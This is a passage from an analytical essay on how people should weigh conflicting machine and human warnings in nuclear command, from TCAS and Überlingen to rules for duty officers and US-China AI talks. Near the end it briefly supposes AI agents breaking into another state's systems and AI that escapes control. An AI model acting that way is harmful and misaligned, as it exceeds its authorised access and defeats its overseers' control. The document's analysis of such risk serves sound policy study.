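TCAS takes precedence partly because it has better measurements. According to BFU, the controller could not have recognised the Boeing's descent on his screen until eight seconds before the collision, because his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. FlightGlobal adds that pilots who think they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. BFU judged that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

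TCAS also operates in a cooperative setting, where both crews want to avoid each other and their computers coordinate. A needless climb usually does little more than waste some fuel and disrupt the flight plan. Nobody, except perhaps a saboteur, gains by tricking TCAS into causing a collision.

Advisories are rare for any one pilot but common enough across all flights for analysts to study. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked compliance in radar recordings from the busiest European airspace and found that even a clear rule does not guarantee it. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that over nine million flight hours, crews followed only 38 per cent of advisories correctly. In 34 per cent of cases they flew in the opposite direction, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from IFATCA, the controllers' federation. Compliance was much better 12 seconds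 after the advisory, but crews were still following almost a third incorrectly. Learmount describes a later case in which a Boeing 767's crew climbed on a controller's order despite an instruction to descend, and missed an Airbus by 400 feet.

Engineers have also used experience to improve the machine. The version of TCAS at Überlingen could reverse an advisory if a crew flew the opposite way, but only under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. Engineers later developed a new version to correct problems with reversals, according to *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the pilots' federation IFALPA.

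A nuclear warning centre has almost none of these advantages. Its software cannot coordinate with the adversary's, the adversary may study the rule to exploit it, and there are no real nuclear attacks from which to learn how often the rule fails. TCAS also deals only with where two aircraft are going, while a leader may need to know why someone launched a missile. A leader who launches ballistic missiles because of a false warning cannot recall them, whereas a crew can level off after a needless climb.

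The closest military equivalents to a TCAS advisory are orders to take shelter or start a ship's damage-control drill. These orders take little effort to carry out and are easy to reverse, so it may be sensible to issue them automatically when a machine gives a warning, as long as the adversary is unlikely to mistake them for preparation for an attack.

### Five rules and three tests

Five rules are plausible for decisions about force. The table shows how each would work in a false alarm, in a real attack and against an adversary who knows the rule.

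| Rule | In a false alarm | In a real attack | Against an adversary who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person always decides | Works if that person has contrary evidence and time to use it | Works if that person believes the warning in time | The adversary can deceive, overload or cut off the person |
| The source with the better record prevails | Works if the record covers similar events | No source has a record on nuclear attacks | The adversary can let a source build up trust, then deceive it |
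| Force requires agreement between independent sources | Prevents force if only one source is wrong | May prevent a response if a sensor is late or destroyed | The adversary can blind one source |
| Any dissent slows the decision | Provides time to find the error | Delays a justified response, possibly more than once | The adversary can create doubts |
| Machines may urge restraint but never escalation | Gives doubtful officers an argument | May persuade people to dismiss a correct warning | The adversary can plant a harmless explanation |

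### What does it mean for a person to decide?

Formal authority gives leaders little real control if their only evidence comes from the machine. Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, thought that the warning system could leave a decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems" (quoted in Sankaran, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, 2019). A president who hears a two-minute spoken summary is in roughly that position. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising them.

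Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, is less worried about leaders deferring to machines. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the use of nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and that leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand that decision to an AI or blindly follow its advice. He expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

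Singer is probably right about who will give the order, but Garwin was concerned with what that person knows. A leader can insist on deciding personally and still accept an assessment that no one in the room can question. Singer also says that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, which weakens political judgement when time is short. Many of the most dangerous options American officials considered in the Cuban missile crisis came from its first days. The officials had time to discard those options, but a leader with seven minutes might not.

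Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes a more positive case for human authority in *Salvific User Error*, an article in *Survival 68.2 (April-May 2026)*. According to a long summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he argues that human doubt, fear and caution make nuclear deterrence more stable, and that officers have prevented nuclear war by following common sense instead of procedure. He doubts that AI could do the same, because a small departure from the expected pattern can confuse it. He notes that in 1960 the Thule radar system reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty when it had detected the moon.

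Somebody should be allowed to disbelieve a machine that reports that much confidence. But Orlando's examples are false alarms, in which any refusal to act looks wise. He also relies heavily on the claim that Stanislav Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, which historians dispute. Disobeying a machine does not always save lives. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew trusted a person over a machine and flew into the other aircraft.

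A lucky decision can also look like good judgement. In November 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Air Force advised against raising American readiness in response. Sankaran quotes the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision" because Perroots did not know how frightened the Soviets might be. His restraint was probably right, but another officer with the same information might have chosen differently.

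Orlando is therefore persuasive about the value of human doubt but less so about relying on disobedience to express it. A procedure that is safe only when somebody breaks it will fail when the officer on duty obeys it. It would be better to give every officer the right to record a doubt and ask for a specific check without risking a reprimand.

### Records, agreement and dissent

It makes sense to let the source with the better record prevail on narrow questions, such as whether to believe Aegis or a shouting sailor about the airliner's altitude. But the records have to be compared separately for each type of claim, and the software's record has to come from the version in use.

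Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the experiment with West Point cadets, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a technology's perceived and actual effectiveness often differ over its life, and that better capabilities may lead to overconfidence. Boeing's 737 MAX, which War on the Rocks gives as an example of modern software going wrong, shows the danger. Its software could push the nose down automatically on data from a single sensor. The sensor gave false readings on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the pilots could not regain control. Giving the machine automatic precedence was a mistake there, although TCAS has shown that it can work in aviation.

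Requiring independent sources to agree before a state uses force is the best protection against an isolated error, but an attacker can exploit this rule by destroying one of the sources. If the state dropped the rule after losing a radar, a single false alarm would be enough to turn a conventional war nuclear. Detonation sensors could replace the missing source, but only after the first warhead had exploded.

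A rule that any dissent slows the decision needs a limit. Suppose ten reviewers, some human and some software, assess a warning of a real attack, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 40 per cent. If every objection started a new delay, a large enough group might never reach a decision, and an adversary who had compromised one program could make it object repeatedly. The rule works better if each objector must name a check that could resolve the objection, and if all objections together can delay the decision by only a fixed amount of time.

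Delay is not always neutral. With 30 seconds left at Überlingen, the crew could not have paused to discuss the copilot's doubt without continuing to descend, which was itself a decision. A nuclear-armed state can wait if it could still retaliate after an attack, and Horowitz expects states confident in that ability to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. States that fear losing their weapons while they wait may therefore be the least willing to adopt a rule that slows decisions, even though they would benefit most from it.

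Supporters of automatic retaliation see an advantage in removing hesitation. War on the Rocks explains that a threat is more believable if the adversary knows nobody can back out of it. Orlando accepts part of this argument, writing that attackers who suspect an automatic response would be less likely to strike. He still concludes that putting AI in charge of the decision would add nothing to a nuclear state's security and would expose everyone to catastrophic risk. Even if automatic retaliation deters deliberate attacks, it can't prevent false alarms.

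### Machines that may only urge restraint

Sankaran proposes an AI algorithm that would challenge alarms by giving reasons to think no attack was happening, even when everyone else feared one. Its developers would train it on past false alerts and failures, and it would use evidence beyond the sensor data. This would give some support to a junior officer who doubted an alarm that others believed. The proposal also suggests a wider rule that machines may report what they detect and advise restraint, but may never recommend force.

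The training data are a serious weakness. They include no real nuclear attack, so the algorithm might learn to classify everything as innocent.

The rule also cannot keep a machine from pushing people towards escalation, because they will notice when it does not object. In the invented crisis from the earlier calculation, one alarm means a 50 per cent chance of attack. Suppose the algorithm objects to 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of real attacks, figures that are also invented.

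| What the algorithm does | Chance of attack, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| It objects | 10% |
| It does not object | 90% |
| It objects, but an attacker could cause an objection in half of real attacks | 36% |

Officers should give little weight to silence from an algorithm designed to urge restraint. They could reasonably treat that silence as a serious warning of attack if the developers had measured how often the algorithm objects during both real attacks and false alarms, but developers can measure only its response to false alarms. When it does object, officers should treat the objection as a reason to make particular checks.

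#### Analysing scenarios before the crisis

AI could also help while there is still time to question it. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes giving a language model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games. He had it work through scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times under varied conditions. In the results, states most often turned to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, before their own survival was at risk. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and few wars ended in a clear victory.

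Keay reports that exercises with human players and his own political and military analysis led to conclusions similar to the model's about when states would use the weapons. This agreement only partly confirms the model's conclusions, because he also gave it findings from war games, so its answers may repeat what earlier players had assumed. He aims to map the ways a war might escalate and does not claim to predict wars. He thinks human judgement must remain central.

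This is a better use of a language model than asking it for advice during a crisis. Staff can reject a poor scenario, consult someone who disagrees and run the exercise again. They could also use the results to write down in advance which evidence would distinguish an attack from an exercise or an accident. The danger is that people who have rehearsed one route to war many times will think they see it in ambiguous data, as the crew of the Vincennes may have seen the attack they expected.

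### A procedure for the duty officer

The following procedure for the duty officer in the invented case combines these rules with practices from earlier cases. We found no evidence that anyone has tested it as a whole.

Suppose any missile took off at 3.11 and the distances match those in Blair's timetable. She has to report her confidence by about 3.15. A radar could first detect the missile between 3.21 and 3.26, and a leader who wanted to fire before it landed would have to choose an option from about 3.28 onwards.

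She first separates the sources and states what each one measured. She includes herself as a source, because her memory is evidence that can also mislead.

| Source | What it measured | What it cannot show | What would make it more or less convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite program | Heat from one point, which it labelled a missile with a score of 87 per cent | Whether the object carries a nuclear weapon, or why anyone launched it | Whether the heat source moves along a missile's path or stays in one place |
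| Radar program | No echo from the area it was covering at 3.15 | Anything below the radar's horizon | A track, or the absence of one at 3.27 with the right area covered |
| Language model | Nothing directly. It processed messages and troop reports | Whether an attack has begun | How many original reports support the rating, and whether the model also used the satellite program's output |
| The duty officer | Nothing new. She remembers the fuel-depot fire | Whether this alarm has the same cause | Whether the software has changed since the spring, and whether there is a depot at this location |

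This removes the apparent contradiction between the satellite and the radar, and it keeps the language model's rating from counting as confirmation of a launch. She should not combine the outputs into a single percentage yet, because she does not know which of them are independent.

Next, she records the dissent and names what would change the judgement. Both have to travel with the warning, since a leader who hears only "medium confidence" can't ask about a doubt that stayed in the warning centre. Her message could be short enough to read aloud in about half a minute:

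> A satellite detected one possible missile at 3.12. Radar could not yet have detected it, and we have no independent confirmation. Intelligence suggests that an attack is likely this week, but that assessment may rest on a single report, and we are checking. I doubt the warning because this program mistook a fire for a launch in the spring. A radar track would support the warning. If there is no track by 3.27 and the radar is covering the right area, the warning is probably false.

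Whoever receives the message should repeat the last three sentences back to her. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen reported what they were doing but had no way to know that the controller had missed it. She has to be able to interrupt the leader's briefing if new evidence arrives. She should look as hard for signs of a real attack, such as further launches or the sudden loss of a radar, as for signs of a mistake.

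The last part is a default for when time runs out. Political leaders should choose it in peacetime, because it depends on which mistake they are more willing to risk. For a state that could still retaliate after an attack, a reasonable default is to take quiet protective measures on the first alarm but not launch nuclear weapons on a warning that no independent source has confirmed. If at 3.27 the radar has neither found a track nor confirmed that it is covering the right area, the leader does not launch. The default also applies if the line between the leader and the warning centre goes dead.

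This default combines parts of the five rules. A person decides after seeing both the evidence and the doubts. Using force requires independent agreement, and dissent leads to a specified check with a deadline. No machine recommends a launch. The consequences of following this default could be terrible if the attack is real. A state that might lose its whole arsenal has less reason to accept it, however the procedure is worded.

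Other decisions need different defaults. Officials who suspected the Chinese ship's cargo could have followed the ship while somebody read the manifest. Gettysburg's crew could not wait in the same way, because an anti-ship missile could have hit them before they completed a form. A crew in that position would have to make most of these decisions beforehand, such as how to treat unidentified aircraft near the carrier when it cannot confirm that its IFF equipment is working.

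Armed forces could test the procedure by giving some crews the table and the message format and letting others use their existing methods. They would need to measure how long the extra steps take and whether recording a dissent makes leaders too reluctant to believe a correct warning, as second opinions did in some of the trust experiments. The exercises would have to simulate real attacks and deceived sensors as well as false alarms.

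## What have states promised, and how could rivals help each other resolve a warning?

The duty officer's procedure leaves the launch decision to a person, as several governments have promised to do. But most of those promises would also allow a president to approve a strike because of one machine-written sentence.

### What the promises cover

| Commitment | Main words | What it covers | Does it still stand? |
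|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Authority over the weapons | Britain does not appear to have withdrawn it |
| US, British and French paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning, advice and launch | None of the three appears to have withdrawn it |
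| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning, advice and launch | It was the Biden administration's policy, and a later one can replace it without Congress |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only | It was a statement by two leaders, not a treaty. Neither country appears to have renounced it |
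| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Mainly the launch order | Yes, as a statement of policy in law |

For conflicting warnings, the most important word in these texts is "informing". In 2022 the three Western governments made a promise about actions critical to informing a leader's decision, which covers the officer who judges a missile track. Biden and Xi promised less, because their promise covered only the decision itself.

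Even the broader promise is ambiguous, because none of the texts defines "critical". For example, the Space Force's proposed filter would discard false missile tracks before an operator saw them. Officials could call this routine data cleaning, or a critical action because it determines what the president can hear about. The promises also don't require anyone to tell the president that AI helped write an assessment or that another system contradicted it.

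Attempts to go further have had limited success. In February 2023 the United States included the "informing and executing" promise in a draft declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version that other states endorsed that November. Congress did not pass a bill that would have banned spending on any system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not binding. A commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not cover every nuclear-armed state, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

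Donald Trump and Xi may have made a wider promise in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He added that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would extend the 2024 understanding to conventional war, but "involved" is a low standard, since Patriot's operators were involved when their batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

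The evidence for this agreement is mainly Bessent's description. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described the summit.

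Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reproduces their declaration. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but none of its four points mentions AI. They remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The Egyptian outlet El Balad notes that they set no timetable for binding talks on reducing their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

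### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is building a system that would let it fire back after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes. Analysts call this early-warning counterstrike, and it amounts to launch on warning. In the Jamestown Foundation article *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) cite a Pentagon assessment that China has both infrared satellites and large radars for this purpose. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology.

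Richter and Tom infer that China probably does not require both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They cite no Chinese rule, relying instead on what Chinese military writers and engineers emphasise. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University treats rapid response as a requirement and barely mentions false alarms. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a research director at a Rocket Force academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

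Richter and Tom also cite Chinese research on sensor fusion. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang have tried to make detection faster and more automatic by combining data from many sensors, and others have used AI to combine several measurements into one result. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of one sensor's errors and keep working if a sensor fails. But they warn that officers short of time may rely on a high-confidence fused result without checking that heat and radar evidence independently support it.

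The inference is plausible, but the article states it more firmly in the summary, where the safeguard is "likely" missing, than in the conclusion, where its absence is hard to judge with high confidence. Engineers in many countries publish research on faster detection, while governments keep secret most of their rules for confirming an attack. A Chinese analyst who had read only the Defense Innovation Unit's request for software that fuses warning data in five seconds might conclude that the United States was abandoning dual phenomenology too.

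Some Chinese writers take false alarms seriously. One, writing in the *PLA Daily*, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces would make false alarms more likely. Chinese engineers have studied what causes false detections by infrared satellites, and proposed combining several scans of the area where a tracked object should appear next. That should help against random noise, but not against something that persistently resembles a missile. A different kind of sensor might show that it isn't one.

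Richter and Tom describe evidence that would change their minds, such as separate AI assessments for each type of sensor, or signs that people make the judgement and use the fused results only as advice. Chinese officials could reveal either without publishing the system's technical limits. Doing so would be useful reassurance, because an American president has as much reason as a Chinese one to want Chinese officers to recognise a false alarm.

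Even a firm rule about two sensors would not cover every weapon. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so they are hard for satellites to detect. Richter and Tom think China wants to track them mainly for air defence. But they cite a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight is nuclear-armed, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first.

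### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia has published conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, but not how its officers would confirm that those conditions had been met. One condition is "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 it added another condition, which is reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. It does not define "reliable". In 2011 a Russian commander said that Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, still existed. There is no good public evidence on whether Perimeter uses AI.

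India and Pakistan each assign nuclear decisions to a command authority under the prime minister. Pakistan has not matched India's promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Neither appears to have published how it would compare conflicting sensor reports, or whether any software in its warning system learns from data.

### Telling a rival before the launch

Usually only the government that launches a missile knows why, and its explanation is most useful before the launch, when nobody has to decide quickly how to respond. Several agreements require or encourage governments to explain launches in advance.

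| Agreement | What members tell each other | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1971 | Nuclear accidents, unidentified objects on warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, if they could lead to nuclear war | An officer has to admit uncertainty to a rival |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1988 | The date, launch area and impact area of long-range ballistic missile launches, at least 24 hours ahead | It does not cover cruise missiles |
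| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | It is voluntary, and China and Pakistan have not joined |
| India and Pakistan, 2005 | Ballistic missile tests, at least three days ahead | It does not cover cruise missiles |
| China and Russia, 2009 | Ballistic missile launches | It does not include the United States |

Russia inherited the two Soviet agreements, which do not depend on New START. When it suspended its part in that treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The United States and Russia send these notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night. A warning officer can compare an alarm with the precise details in a notice, but only if the notice reaches her. In 1995, Norway's notice did not reach the Russian officers on warning duty.

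The United States and China have no known standing agreement to notify each other before missile launches. In September 2024 China gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon called that a step in the right direction. A regular arrangement would be better, because when a country gives notice only sometimes, a launch without notice is hard to interpret.

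The 1971 agreement comes closest to covering a disputed warning. If an American program reports an object that officers can't identify and that might lead to nuclear war, the United States has promised to tell Russia immediately. Russia can then reply that it launched a satellite, or that it has detected the object too. Officers may hesitate to notify Russia, since doing so reveals what their sensors can detect and, if Russia is really attacking, shows that its missiles have caused confusion. But in most false alarms, the other side has good reason to help.

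### When is a denial worth believing?

After the Cuban missile crisis, in which some messages between the leaders took hours to arrive, Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963. It carried written messages, which staff could translate carefully and keep. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Soviet officers could detect American aircraft but not tell what they were for. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that the aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, USS Liberty, and were not joining the fighting.

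That message was believable partly because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. A bare denial is much weaker evidence because an attacker would deny it too. In the crisis example, one alarm gave a 50 per cent chance of attack. Suppose the rival would deny an attack in 95 per cent of false alarms and 90 per cent of real attacks. A denial then lowers the chance only to 49 per cent. Now suppose it could supply evidence that officers can check in half of false alarms, but could fake it in only 2 per cent of real attacks. Such evidence would lower the chance to 4 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

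The evidence a government can offer depends on whether a missile was launched. After an accidental launch, it could give the missile's course and intended target, and the rival's radar operators could check whether the missile followed that course. If no missile took off, the government has no launch data to share and must find another way to prove that nothing happened. It could keep its bombers visibly on the ground, though that would not rule out an attack by submarines.

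Shared warning data would be more convincing. For a few weeks around the start of 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched missile-warning data, in case a computer date error caused a false alarm. That June, the two countries agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. A state might still suspect a rival of supplying false data, so the centre would have worked best as an addition to each side's own sensors.

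Rivals also have reasons to disbelieve each other. Russian officials denied for weeks that they planned to invade Ukraine before Russia did so in 2022. A Russian denial during a later crisis in Europe would carry less weight, even if it were true. Deepfakes make the problem worse, so staff need a way to authenticate messages without relying on recognising the speaker.

An honest answer can also arrive too late. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. The 2005 agreement did not cover cruise missiles, and its requirement of three days' notice could not be met for an accident. The two armies' hotline was more useful in May 2025, when senior officers used it to agree a ceasefire. India and Pakistan are so close together that a call is more likely to prevent a second exchange of missiles than to explain the first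 missile before it lands.

Rivals sometimes refuse to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had also suspended talks under a maritime safety agreement in 2022 to protest the House speaker's visit to Taiwan. The two militaries resumed those talks in 2024 and met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They discussed air and maritime encounters, in which one side may need a quick explanation from the other.

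### The US-China AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the idea of talks came from the leaders' summit in Beijing that May. Bessent's stated aim at the time was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

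The governments describe the arrangement differently. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, SI, but China's statement kept "AI".

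China and the United States also seem to disagree about whether the talks have already started. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held the first session during trade talks in September. According to the American account in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the November talks are the "inaugural" ones. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits the Chinese version better.

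It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but at a leaders' summit, not in the dialogue between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin, introducing a column by Gilad Abiri (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month.

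#### What counts as an incident?

The public descriptions leave out most of what an officer would need to know before using the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks who will be at each end and whether the agreement defines an "incident". It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who calls an AI hotline a step in the right direction but points out that if AI agents broke into sensitive systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

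Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the countries would probably use it if an AI agent from one gained unauthorised access to the other's computers. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be before they share it. Technical staff would probably have to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

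These proposals mainly concern AI that escapes control or attacks something, but a wrong warning might never leave the country whose system produced it. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship happened inside the US military, and officers probably wouldn't have reported it to Beijing as an AI incident while they still believed it. They would have needed to ask about the cargo rather than admit a fault.

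The choice of officials is another weakness. Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue under an arrangement for trade talks, which may help it survive because both governments want to keep trading. But a treasury secretary is not responsible for missile warning, and the public descriptions do not mention a link to either country's warning centres. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems" and that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents.

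Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the maritime safety agreement. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. The 2022 suspension of talks under the maritime agreement shows that they can still break down when relations worsen. Regular meetings should still help, because technical staff who already know each other can agree on message formats and authentication before a crisis.

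The two governments could also borrow from the 1971 agreement and promise to notify each other when their warning systems detect unidentified objects or when there are signs of interference with those systems. They could add cases in which an AI system reports an attack that other sensors do not support. They could make this promise without agreeing on what AI is or what to call it. An American officer would have to be able to reach a Chinese counterpart at any hour, and both would need permission to answer questions without first asking their leaders.
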